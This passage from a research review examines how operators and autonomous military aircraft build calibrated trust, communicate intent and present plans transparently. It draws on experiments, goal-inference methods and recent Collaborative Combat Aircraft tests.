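The reason is useful only because faulty aircraft seldom give one. If they gave reasons as readily as healthy aircraft do, the chance of a fault would stay at 34 per cent after the operator received one. An operator who did not know this would still put the chance at 6 per cent and might let a failing aircraft fly on, which is misuse. If healthy aircraft nearly always give a reason and faulty ones rarely do, the lack of a reason also strongly suggests a fault.

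The reliability record supplies only the starting figure, a 5 per cent chance of a fault. Another aircraft with the same record might change course so often to avoid traffic that it makes unplanned turns half the time even when healthy. A turn would then leave the chance of a fault at 5 per cent. If a healthy aircraft turned only once in 200 occasions, the same turn would raise the chance to 84 per cent. The operator has to know what the aircraft does when it is working properly, and why, to tell these cases apart.

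A faulty machine may give a fluent explanation that is wrong. The Fire Scout, for example, could have announced a landing that matched its false altimeter reading. The machine's explanation is better evidence when the operator can check it against something the fault has not affected, such as a weather report from another source.

### Stated intent and observed reliability

Joseph Lyons, a scientist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, has led several experiments on whether people trust a machine more when they know its intent. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), Lyons and colleagues showed 320 people a video of a robot that checked three visitors' credentials and used a non-lethal weapon on one of them, who was working with the researchers. Each participant encountered one of eight combinations of the robot's reliability (two versions) and its stated social intent (four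 versions).

In the 2021 experiment, reliability affected both trust and perceived trustworthiness, while stated intent affected only perceived trustworthiness. *Trusting Robocop*, an earlier study of a security robot, shows how researchers measure the two. They measure trust by how willing people are to depend on the robot, using statements such as "I would rely on the robot without hesitation," and trustworthiness by how people rate its ability, benevolence and integrity. Participants in the 2021 experiment rated a robot described as self-sacrificing higher on benevolence and integrity than robots with other stated intents, but the experiment did not show that they were more willing to depend on it.

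A later experiment did find an effect on trust. In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) told 340 online participants that a security robot was either benevolent or self-protective, and people trusted the benevolent robot more. Intent also seemed to matter most when the robot could choose whether to act on it. If that holds for aircraft, an operator who delegates goals has more need to know the machine's intent than one who sets every waypoint.

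Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability, but neither experiment made the participants vulnerable to the robot. It is also easy to program a bad robot to state good intentions, so such a statement on its own resembles the reason in the last row of the table.

Reasons for a particular action may be more useful. In an experiment described in Lyons and colleagues' 2021 review, participants worked with a route planner that sometimes recommended redirecting an unmanned aircraft. When they could see the reason for a recommendation, they complied twice as often, and the earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. Perhaps people who can judge a reason on its merits depend less on their general opinion of the machine.

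Explaining a robot's reasoning may do less to earn people's trust than making the robot reliable, according to a study reported in the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019). Explanations still have value, however. Konaev and colleagues describe simulations for a Defense Department research programme in which a robotic mule accompanied an infantry squad and displayed its goal, its priority and the extra fuel it expected to use. Participants understood the robot best when they could see its intent, reasoning and likely results. Showing them its uncertainty as well did not further increase their trust.

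These findings are consistent if explanations mainly help people understand a machine and its reliability mainly determines whether they trust it. That would be sensible, because an operator who has seen several plausible explanations followed by failures should give the next one little weight.

### One unreliable aircraft among four

A pilot who directs several aircraft has to decide whether one aircraft's mistake is a reason to trust the others less. In laboratory experiments, participants usually did lose trust in the others, which researchers call the pull-down or contagion effect. Lyons, Janine Mator and colleagues tested for this effect with 13 experienced fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* Dolan (2024) reports the main findings in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, and Mator and Piper describe the procedure in *The contagion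 effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*.

Each pilot flew six missions in a cockpit simulator with four Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In four missions, one aircraft lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error, after which a controller pointed it out by radio. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one aircraft to attack an important ground target, which gave the researchers a behavioural measure to compare with the pilots' ratings of trust.

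The unreliable aircraft did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three, but it did increase the pilots' mental workload. Pilots who trusted the aircraft more reported less workload. The researchers also tested whether giving some aircraft different names and suggesting that their capabilities differed would help pilots judge them separately, but it made no significant difference.

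This evidence is encouraging but weak. With 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to replicate it. Pilots could also easily attribute the error to one aircraft, because the controller identified it if they did not.

Judging each aircraft separately can also be a mistake. If one lags because its engine is worn, the pilot has no reason to doubt the rest, but if the cause is a flaw in software that all four share, the pilot should trust all of them less. The two faults could look identical from the cockpit, so the pilot would need to know why the aircraft lagged as well as which one it was.

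### Soldiers who kept doing the work by hand

In 2020, the Army was able to observe trust under more realistic conditions when 12 soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, tried out armed robotic vehicles. Eight drove the robots and fired the robots' weapons from inside modified armoured vehicles, which the other four operated. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* that, despite substantial training, the soldiers chose to do many tasks manually and were slow to use the new technology.

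The four robot crews still performed well. Each completed seven live-fire engagements, each worth up to 100 points, with 70 needed to qualify. Three crews scored between 600 and 685 points in total, and the least experienced scored 299. But trust was low. On a trustworthiness scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, the robots received an average of 1.57 from the operators who drove them and 3.50 from the gunners.

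We cannot tell from the gunnery scores whether this was disuse, because the soldiers did too much by hand to show whether the automation could have done the work better. The vehicles were early prototypes with technical faults and a low speed limit in autonomous mode, so the soldiers may have been right to rely on them so little. Brewer and colleagues also suspect that the systems gave too little information when something went wrong, which would have made it hard for the soldiers to tell which functions they could safely use.

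The gunners also had a low opinion of the robots' autonomous driving, although they never used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that they may have picked up this opinion from the operators. If so, distrust can spread through a crew without new evidence about the machine.

### What a machine can estimate about its operator

Communication in the other direction raises a similar problem. A machine is not vulnerable as a person is, but it can estimate its operator's goals, reliability and attention. It can compare instructions with those goals. The estimate of reliability, based for example on how often people enter a wrong altitude at a given stage of a flight, helps determine how odd an instruction must be before the machine queries it. The estimate of attention helps determine when to send a message and whether the operator is likely to notice it. Before the Grand Forks crash, for example,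 software that compared the Global Hawk's altitude with what the crew appeared to know might have warned them that the aircraft was too high.

Researchers have made some progress in estimating how much the operator trusts the machine. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, collected data from 51 people who each supervised a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres wide. The supervisor used a slider to set how widely the robots spread out. Spreading them more widely covered the ground faster but made them less reliable at detecting survivors.

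The model updates its estimate of the supervisor's trust, T, from the previous estimate and the robots' performance, P. Leaving out a term for the environment, the simplest version is:

- when performance is below a set threshold, next T = αT + γP
- when performance is at or above it, next T = βT + δP

The researchers fit the four coefficients to the data. A separate pair for poor performance lets the model represent trust that falls quickly after a failure and recovers slowly, which a single linear equation cannot do. Other rules keep the estimate between 0 and 100 per cent. The researchers also grouped people who responded in similar ways. A system could then match a new supervisor to a group and track their trust without constantly interrupting them with questionnaires.

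A low estimate of trust could signal to the machine that its supervisor is likely to intervene. But the machine can use the estimate to calibrate trust only if it also has a measure of its own performance. Software designed only to keep trust high would encourage misuse.

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes that search and rescue teams aim for trust that is good enough for the task. A robot might try to raise a person's trust, but it might also lower that trust when its abilities no longer suit the conditions, or hand over more control so that the task requires less trust. People and robots would each estimate their teammates' capability, predictability and integrity. People would still make moral choices, such as whether a robot should keep watching a building or help a civilian escape.

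Methods for detecting the operator's mistakes are less developed. In 2021, Lyons and colleagues found little research on algorithms that could recognise errors in human performance and offer help.

### Does trust have to be mutual?

Many Western armed forces practise mission command, in which a commander states a mission's purpose and limits but lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Most of these forces list mutual trust among its principles. A commander who trusts subordinates can give them freedom, and subordinates who trust the commander can act on incomplete orders and take risks. If machines are to become subordinates, this suggests that trust between them and their commanders should also be mutual.

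Hepworth and colleagues disagree. They accept that a machine cannot trust its commander, but argue that the commander can still have enough confidence in the machine to delegate to it. They write that this one-way trust "can possibly be sufficient" for their fictional mission, as long as the machine is reliable and people continue to oversee it.

In their story, a driverless vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery during a battle. It offers three routes, and the commander picks one with partial cover and tells it to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves this later. The soldier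 reaches the hospital.

The story shows that one-way trust is a coherent idea, but not that it works, because Hepworth and colleagues invented both the vehicle's competence and the happy ending. Human oversight, one of their own conditions, also lapses when the radio fails. The mission then depends on how well the vehicle has represented the commander's priorities. The commander's trust is one-way, but it is justified only because information about intent has passed in both directions. Before leaving, the vehicle repeats the mission, route and main limits back to the commander, who could have corrected a misunderstanding then.

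A larger gap in the argument is that the commander never makes a mistake. The vehicle has to find its way around a tree, but it never receives an order that would defeat the purpose of the mission. If the commander had entered the coordinates of the wrong hospital, confidence in the vehicle would not help, and might make things worse if it led the commander to skip the read-back. The vehicle would need some basis for doubting the order.

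Much of the dispute therefore depends on what trust means. If trust is an attitude that only someone with something at stake can hold, Hepworth and colleagues are right that a machine cannot return it. But a machine still relies on its operator to some degree. A machine that executes every valid command, whatever the evidence, relies on its operator completely. Lee and See would call this overtrust in a person. The Global Hawk relied on its mission plan in this way. It needed a limit on that reliance, which is a much more modest requirement than trust between comrades.

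Setting that limit is difficult because the past record of an operator or a machine is a poor guide to whether an unusual new order or turn is a mistake. A pilot who often mistypes altitudes may still have a good reason for ordering an unusual one, such as traffic that the aircraft cannot detect. If the pilot can enter that reason with the order, the machine can check it before objecting.

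## How can a machine learn what the operator wants beyond the literal command?

An operator can state the purpose of an order, or the machine can try to infer it from what the operator does. Stating it takes time that a busy operator may not have, and an inference may be wrong, so designers have to decide which parts of intent are worth stating.

Schneider's Air Force Institute of Technology dissertation, *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* (2020), separates the why, the what and the how of a task. On a surveillance flight, the why is the mission itself. The what is a series of steps: find the target, confirm its identity, set up a flight pattern, keep the target in view and report. The how is the choice of sensor, distance, altitude and speed, which operators say depends on the situation. With the same command to watch the target, an operator may want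 high speed and one detailed pass if the enemy can detect the aircraft, or slower flight against a less capable enemy, which saves fuel and allows more time over the target.

### Commander's intent

Under mission command, commanders give subordinates a statement of commander's intent, which sets out the operation's purpose, its limits and its end state, the situation that should exist when the operation is over. Commanders write orders before they know what the enemy will do, and the statement helps subordinates recognise when a task no longer serves its purpose. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) note in *Humans and Autonomy* that soldiers are free to show initiative as long as they understand the intent of their original orders.

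Some evidence suggests that the practice helps human teams. Schneider cites a 1999 study by Entin and Serfaty in which teams performed better when their leaders had learned to share the main points of their thinking from time to time. Team members also started coordinating more without explicit messages, apparently because they could work out what the leader would want.

A machine can't use such a statement until someone turns it into conditions that software can test. A human scout who hears "don't alert the occupants" knows that people notice engine noise, especially on a still night. An aircraft needs a minimum distance or a model of how far its noise carries. The 5 per cent limit on detours in Hepworth and colleagues' story was one such condition.

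### Calling a play

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a shorter way to state intent, called Playbook after the plays a sports team rehearses. A play is a task that designers and operators have worked out in advance. It defines a goal and an acceptable range of behaviour for each vehicle. The operator calls the play by name and fills in details such as the place and time, and the software plans the rest.

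The operator can also decide how much to specify. Someone in a hurry might give only the name of the play, while someone with more time might also choose the vehicle, fix part of the route or forbid an area. The operator and the software share a model that breaks large tasks into smaller ones, so the operator can give instructions at any level.

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested the idea in three experiments, reported in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, waypoints or both. As the title indicates, the flexible interface improved performance. This makes sense because a play saves time when it fits the situation, and operators can still use waypoints when no play fits. *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic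 environments* describes a similar arrangement for combat aircraft, in which a pilot assigns high-level tasks to software agents aboard the unmanned aircraft.

The main weakness of a play is that it contains its designers' assumptions, as the Global Hawk's speed rule did. A play for watching a building might set a distance that suits a noisy town but is far too close for a quiet valley. An operator who has called it fifty times may no longer remember what distance it uses. Schneider argues that the more abstract the play, the more the machine may need to know about the situation and the operator's wishes to carry it out properly.

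### Ranking what matters

In Schneider's own framework, Operationalized Intent, the operator still says what to do. Alongside that command, the system keeps a list of constraints and a ranked list of quality goals, which describe how the operator wants the work done.

Quality goals often conflict. In the version Schneider built for remotely piloted aircraft, one goal is to maximise time on station, which requires saving fuel. Two others, reaching a target on time and staying manoeuvrable, require speed, which uses more fuel. The designers fix the set of goals in advance, and only their order changes during a flight. Schneider doesn't recommend a particular number of goals, but warns that fewer than five are likely to produce crude behaviour and that more than ten begin to strain an operator's memory.

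Each constraint's status is "normal" when it isn't affecting the aircraft's behaviour, "enforced" when it is, and "overridden" when the operator has told the system to ignore it. Operators can override soft constraints but not hard ones. A minimum safe altitude, for example, has to be soft because otherwise the aircraft could never land.

Separating goals from constraints forces designers to make vague instructions precise. "Operate safely" works poorly as a quality goal because nobody would agree to rank it below anything else, and it does not specify what the software should change. Schneider splits it into a hard constraint that the aircraft must never exceed critical thresholds and a quality goal that it should avoid operating outside the normal range. The aircraft can then run its engine hard when something more important requires it, but never beyond the critical thresholds.

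A program called the intent agent keeps the list for each operator and passes it to the rest of the software. Without the agent, the autopilot might slow down to save fuel while the route planner assumed the operator wanted speed.

### One task in several forms

In an invented example, an unmanned aircraft is to watch a farmhouse before a patrol arrives at dawn. The table shows this task as a literal command and in each of the richer forms.

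| Form | The order | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Literal command | Circle the farmhouse at 12,000 feet until 05:00. | Why, what to look for, and when to do something else |
| Commander's intent | Purpose: let the patrol approach safely. End state: by 05:00 the patrol leader knows how many people are in the house. Limits: stay south of the river and don't alert the occupants. | The route, altitude and sensor, and what would alert the occupants |
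| Play | "Overwatch" on the farmhouse, 02:00 to 05:00, infrared camera, reports to the patrol leader. | The purpose, and whether the play's standard distance suits this valley |
| Operationalized Intent | Task: watch the farmhouse. Priorities: 1. stay unnoticed; 2. see detail; 3. stay as long as possible. Constraints: stay south of the river (hard, normal); minimum safe altitude (soft, normal). | The purpose, and how much detail to give up for a slightly lower risk of discovery |

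The last gap is that a ranking puts staying unnoticed above seeing detail without specifying by how much. Software that followed the ranking literally would keep the aircraft too far away to be noticed or to see anything. Weights would solve this, but few operators could say whether stealth matters 1.4 or 2.3 times as much as a clear picture.

Suppose two people leave the farmhouse in a truck at 03:00. Whether the aircraft should follow them depends on the purpose of its mission. Under the commander's intent in the table, it should report the departure and stay, because the patrol still needs to know who is in the house. If the purpose were to discover where the occupants get their weapons, it should follow the truck. The play doesn't cover this case unless its designers anticipated it, and the ranked priorities apply equally well to watching the house or the truck.

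An operator can combine these forms, for example by calling a play, stating its purpose in one sentence and letting the system keep the current ranking. Many orders will still arrive without a stated purpose, and the machine can then use only the operator's actions to infer it.

### Inferring a goal from an action

Working out a person's goal from their actions is called plan recognition or goal inference. The usual method applies Bayes' rule to a list of possible goals:

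P(goal | action) is proportional to P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of each goal before the operator acts. P(action | goal) is the likelihood, the probability of the action if the operator has that goal. The software multiplies the two for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 100 per cent.

In the farmhouse example, after the truck leaves, the aircraft's software assigns a prior probability of 0.3 to the operator wanting to follow the truck and 0.7 to the operator wanting to keep watching the house. The operator then enters a waypoint two miles down the road. The probability of entering such a waypoint is 0.8 for an operator who wants to follow the truck and 0.1 for one who wants to keep watching the house, who might be looking for a better angle.

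| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the waypoint | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the truck | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 77% |
| Keep watching the house | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 23% |

So after a single waypoint, the goal that was less likely becomes the more likely one. If the operator adds a second waypoint further along the road, and the same likelihoods apply, the chance that the goal is to follow the truck rises to about 96 per cent. At 77 per cent, after only the first waypoint, the software might reasonably prepare a route for following the truck, but it would be rash to turn the only camera away from the house.

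The likelihoods are hard to find. Experts can write them down, or software can learn them from recordings of earlier missions. A planning program can also estimate them by comparing the operator's action with the most efficient way to reach each goal. One common formula makes the likelihood proportional to e^(−βd), where d is how much longer the action makes the best plan, and a higher β assumes a more efficient operator. Suppose β is 0.2 per minute, and the waypoint adds nothing to a plan for following the truck but ten minutes to a plan for watching the house. The action then counts about seven times (e²) as strongly for following the truck as for watching the house. With a very high β, even a small detour would count as strong evidence against a goal.

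With a planner, nobody has to record what operators do in every situation. When the mission changes, the planner can work out new routes and compare the operator's actions with them. Someone still has to supply the goals.

### Missing goals and slips

Bayes' rule can only divide the probability among the goals on the list. Suppose the operator entered the waypoint to avoid another aircraft, a goal the designers left out. The software would still report a 77 per cent chance that the operator wanted to follow the truck. That figure is so high largely because the list omits the real goal. If the list had included avoiding traffic, with a prior of 0.2 and a likelihood of 0.9, and the other priors had shrunk in proportion, the chances would have been 45 per cent for following the truck, 42 per cent for avoiding traffic and 13 per cent for watching the house.

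The sum of the products before the final division can sometimes show that none of the listed goals explains the waypoint. In the original example the sum is 0.31, so the listed goals explain the waypoint fairly well. If the operator had entered a waypoint forty miles away, with likelihoods of 0.002 and 0.001, the sum would have been only 0.0013, but the division would still have produced normal-looking probabilities of 46 and 54 per cent. Software that also checked the sum could report that neither goal explained the waypoint and prompt the operator to clarify. This would not have helped with the unlisted traffic, because following the truck explained that waypoint well enough.

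The calculation fails in a different way when the operator makes a slip. Suppose the operator wanted to keep watching the house but typed one wrong digit, which put the waypoint on the road. The calculation assumes the operator chose the waypoint for a reason, so it again favours following the truck. If the software then adjusted the camera and altitude to suit that goal, it would help the operator carry out a mistake. Similarly, software that inferred a goal from the Global Hawk's 155-knot taxi speed might have concluded that the crew wanted to take off.

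Between 9 and 15 months, infants learn to recognise what someone is trying to do, even when the person fails, according to child development research that Schneider cites. For software to do the same, its likelihoods must include the chance of a slip and the forms that slips usually take, such as swapped digits. The machine can then treat operator error as one possible explanation for an order, which is the basis for detecting mistaken instructions.

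Operationalized Intent represents the operator's priorities and deliberately does not judge whether they suit the situation. This is a reasonable choice for a system meant to follow its operator smoothly, but such a system would adopt mistaken priorities as readily as good ones.

### From the Pilot's Associate to synthetic wingmen

Attempts to infer a pilot's intent began in the 1980s and led to the Pilot's Associate, a US military prototype of a software assistant for the cockpit and one of the "associate systems" that Schneider describes. Experts built a graph that connected actions to plans and plans to goals. The software traced the pilot's actions through the graph to find the goals they served, then acted to help. It could replan a whole mission when it inferred that the pilot's intent had changed. The system relied on pilots having had similar training, which makes their actions easier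 to interpret.

Schneider lists several reasons why these systems did not gain wide acceptance. Each graph suited only one aircraft and needed new work and testing whenever the aircraft or its operations changed. The software also assumed that pilots would pursue their goals by the methods its designers had written down. Most seriously, the pilot could not easily see what the software had concluded, and so had trouble correcting it. A later version for helicopters let the crew and the software communicate about the current task, which its developers identified as a key to its success.

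Miller worked on that helicopter system and later argued that inferring intent is so prone to error that operators should state it by calling plays. Schneider proposes a compromise in which the operator states what to do and the machine infers only how. The how may be easier to infer, since it depends largely on circumstances the machine can measure, such as fuel, weather and distance from the enemy. It has also been studied less. Of the 21 entries in Schneider's survey of intent inference, 19 involved estimating what a person was trying to do.

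Explicit statements are less practical for a synthetic wingman, an unmanned aircraft that flies in formation with a crewed fighter. The fighter's pilot may limit radio transmissions to avoid detection, and an enemy may jam the rest. When the pilot turns sharply without sending a message, the wingman has to decide whether the pilot is attacking, escaping or avoiding another aircraft. A human wingman can draw on the preflight briefing and years of shared training. Engineers have to decide which parts of that knowledge to store on board an unmanned wingman and what it should do when several explanations remain plausible.

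### Can software estimate an operator's priorities?

Schneider tested the inference of priorities with four pilots and three sensor operators of remotely piloted aircraft, who averaged 1,489 flight hours. Each flew three simulated missions in which events interrupted the original task. In one, the operator watched a compound until an important suspect drove away, then followed the car and eventually received an order to strike. At set points, the experimenters paused the simulation and asked the operator to rank nine quality goals.

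To compare two rankings, Schneider adds up how many places apart each goal is in the two lists and divides by the largest possible total, which is 40 for nine goals. Identical rankings score 0, and the most different ones score 1. Two random rankings score 0.67 on average, a difference of about three places per goal.

Schneider trained a machine-learning program on most of the missions and tested it on five others. The program's estimates had a median difference of 0.40 to 0.45, depending on the version, from the rankings operators gave at about the same time. That is clearly better than chance, but the typical goal was still about two places out in a list of nine.

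Some of this error came from real differences between people. The program did worst on two of the five test missions, both from operators whose rankings on those missions differed most from everyone else's. Schneider calls these operators' perspective "not wrong only different". A program that learns what most operators want will misread an unusual operator, who may have noticed something the others missed.

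The program also missed some events that changed operators' priorities. It did not react when the aircraft lost contact with its control station, because the data did not include the link's status. It also did not react to a generator failure, although the data recorded it. It did better towards the end of one mission, when operators had to support friendly troops under fire. This situation was familiar to the operators, and they largely agreed with one another.

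The version given the operator's identity and current top goal performed best over whole missions. Some improvement was to be expected, because the top goal was part of the answer. But the result suggests a sensible division of work in which the operator states one priority, which takes a second or two, and the machine estimates the others. The study did not test whether this would help a crew, because no software on the simulated aircraft acted on the estimates.

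### Orders in ordinary language

Stating a purpose takes less effort if the operator can speak to the machine. *Collaborating with Autonomous Agents*, by Trujillo, Cross and colleagues, described work at NASA's Langley Research Center on spoken commands for small drones, before large language models. The software could already make a drone take off, return and land in response to speech. The researchers proposed adding keywords for search missions. An operator would ask for a grid or concentric circles, then give the altitude, starting point and overlap between passes in any order, and the software would turn these into waypoints.

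This frees the operator from placing each waypoint, but the order still describes only a flight pattern, without indicating whether the drone is looking for a lost hiker or a broken power line. Trujillo and colleagues also suggested that the vehicle should state what it had understood, as pilots read back instructions from air traffic control. A read-back can reveal that the software mistook "forty" for "fourteen", but it can reveal a misunderstood purpose only if the order stated that purpose.

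A large language model can accept commands in wording that no designer listed. Typically, it receives the operator's sentence, a map and a list of tasks the aircraft can perform. It produces a structured order, such as the name of a play with its place and time, and conventional software then calculates the route and checks it against fuel and airspace limits. Letting the model choose among tested tasks is safer than letting it steer the aircraft.

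An operator might tell an aircraft, "Keep an eye on the farmhouse, but break off if the patrol gets into trouble." The model has to identify the right farmhouse, choose the overwatch play and turn "trouble" into something the aircraft can detect, such as gunfire or a call for help. It fills these gaps with what people usually mean by such words, which works like the prior in Bayes' rule. If this patrol uses "trouble" to mean a broken-down vehicle, the model's guess will be wrong. The plan may still look complete, without showing which parts the operator specified and which the model filled in.

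Error rates for such systems therefore depend heavily on what the tester counts. Suppose a model turns 100 spoken orders into plans and the aircraft can fly 97 of them, but in nine of those 97 it would watch the wrong building or ignore the condition about the patrol. The error rate is 3 per cent if testers count only the plans the aircraft can't fly, and 12 per cent if they also count those that don't match what the operators meant. The route-checking software would catch only the first three, because the aircraft can fly the other nine. To find those, testers have to ask the operators what they wanted.

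### How pilots direct Collaborative Combat Aircraft

F-22 pilots sent their first commands to unmanned jets from a tablet. On October 21, 2025, a pilot used one to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, an older unmanned jet standing in for the new aircraft, over a test range in Nevada, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* explains that the tablet worked through a computing module that makes it easier to add software to the F-22. The F-22 has one seat, so its pilot has to direct the other aircraft while flying.

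In a later flight from Edwards Air Force Base, an F-22 again directed an MQ-20. Army Recognition reports that the commands, sent over a tactical data link, covered manoeuvres, waypoints, a combat air patrol and the engagement of an airborne threat. These commands differ greatly in how much intent they convey. A waypoint gives a place. "Combat air patrol" is more like a play, since the aircraft has to guard an area against other aircraft and work out the flying itself. An order to engage a threat gives a goal and a target.

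The new aircraft first took commands from the ground. In February 2026, Military Times (2026) reported that a YFQ-42A had followed "precise commands" from a ground operator for more than four hours. Crewed fighters flew alongside both types of CCA that summer but did not control them (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*).

That changed with the F-22 test in early October, which used a single YFQ-44A, the prototype of the FQ-44. D'Urso reports that the Air Force called the pilot an "airborne 'quarterback'". The YFQ-44A's autonomy software turned the pilot's directives into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The quarterback comparison suggests something close to Playbook, in which the person calls the play and the other players know their parts.

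By November, CCAs had also flown in formation with one another and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). They used Shield AI's Hivemind autonomy software, whereas the YFQ-42A's first semi-autonomous mission had used Sidekick, from Collins Aerospace. If both remain in service, they will have to interpret a directive the same way, or a pilot who calls one play may get two different responses.

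The commands in these accounts mostly give the aircraft a task and often a place, and the software has to work out how to carry out the task from its own rules. The purpose of the mission remains largely known only to the pilot. This may be enough while an operator can watch and correct a single aircraft, but it leaves the same gap as the truck at the farmhouse. Suppose a CCA is flying a combat air patrol and an intruder turns back. The aircraft should let the intruder go and stay close if the patrol is there to protect a tanker, but it should probably give chase if the aim is to destroy enemy fighters.

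## How can a machine show the operator what it is about to do and why?

Suppose the pilot in the last example ordered the combat air patrol to protect a tanker but never told the aircraft that this was the purpose. The intruder turns back, and the aircraft's software selects a pursuit. The pilot can still prevent the mistake if the display shows the planned pursuit early enough and in a form that someone flying a fighter can take in.

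### What, why and what next

Designers of displays that show a machine's intent and reasoning often start from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator understand a machine's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. It sorts the information the operator needs into three levels. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasons, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are.

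The table shows what the pilot might see at each level before the aircraft leaves its patrol.

| Level | Message | What the pilot can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1: what | "Leaving patrol area to pursue intruder." | Whether a pursuit is wanted at all |
| 2: why | "Intruder within reach, fuel sufficient, no aircraft listed for protection." | Whether the software has the relevant facts |
| 3: what next | "In missile range in 3 to 5 minutes. Patrol area empty for 10 to 14 minutes." | Whether the result is acceptable |

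A pilot who is already thinking about the tanker could cancel the pursuit after the first message alone. The second message shows the cause of the mistake, so the pilot can add the tanker to the list before another intruder appears. The third would alert a pilot who had approved of the pursuit without considering what it left unguarded.

In Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which inspired the SAT model, each level builds on the one below. The SAT levels are instead separate kinds of information, so a display can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected result. Here, those two messages would let the operator stop this pursuit but not prevent the next one.

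Uncertainty is the hardest part to display well. A rise in the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but it moves the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over bare probabilities. They also advise stating the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people tend to take bigger risks when thinking about losses. This advice seems doubtful for a display that should expose mistakes, since "90 per cent likely to succeed" gives a busy pilot little reason to look for them.

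The model aims at calibrated trust, so a transparent display should make operators trust an unreliable machine less.

### Experiments with the IMPACT planner

The best-known tests of the model come from IMPACT, a US Defense Department project in which one operator directs several unmanned vehicles of different kinds by calling plays. Researchers simulated this setup, with a software planner recommending plans and college students choosing which to use.

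Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, gave each participant 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of transparency. For every mission, the planner recommended a first choice and an alternative. The first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because the planner lacked outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent. Participants therefore had to check the planner's advice against information only they had.

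Stowers and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a different layout and separated the planner's uncertainty from its other predictions. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) compare the two experiments in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*.

| | Mercado and colleagues | Stowers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Least information shown | The plan | The plan and the reasons for it |
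| Most information shown | Plan, reasons, and predictions with uncertainty | Plan, reasons, and predictions with uncertainty |
| Best use of advice | With the most information | With the most information |
| Response time | No increase | Increased |
| Workload | No increase | No increase |
| Trust in the planner | Rose with more information | Rose for its ability to analyse information |

The difference in response time matters for aviation, but its cause is unclear. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that participants in the second experiment spent longer reading. The first experiment presented the information through text, map symbols and a pie chart. The second moved most of it to a separate area below the map, with text and sliding bars. Either the new layout or the separate uncertainty information could have slowed people down.

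Both experiments also favoured transparency in one respect, because the planner's mistakes were missing facts, and a list of the facts it used would show what was missing. If the planner had instead relied on a false reading, like the Fire Scout's, nothing would be missing from the list.

### Catching the wrong advice

Using advice well means accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which researchers call a correct rejection. A display can improve the overall score without helping people catch errors, because most of the advice is right. In an invented example, a planner's advice is right on 75 of 100 missions.

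| | Right advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who always agrees | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Operator with a plain display | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Operator with a fuller display | 73 | 12 | 85 |

The fuller display leads to ten more good decisions, but the operator also accepts three more bad plans. A standard measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong can improve even when this happens. The measure, from signal detection theory, is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of right advice they accept, F is the share of wrong advice they accept, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. In the example, d′ rises from 1.1 to 1.9. The operator has become better at telling good advice from bad but also much readier to agree, and when the advice is wrong, the greater readiness to agree outweighs the better discernment.

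Correct rejection is the most important measure for an operator who is the last check on an unmanned aircraft. Accepting a bad plan, such as one to taxi at 155 knots, can destroy the aircraft, while rejecting a sound plan usually only loses time or efficiency.

The invented figures resemble some real findings. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) report that in two earlier studies with unmanned vehicles, transparency helped people mainly by getting them to accept more good advice. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, however, it led people to reject less of the bad advice and made them worse at telling it from the good. A detailed forecast can make a machine look competent, and in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Chen (2021) warns, based on Bhaskara's work, that predictions, the third level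 of the model, may lead people to trust an unreliable machine too much.

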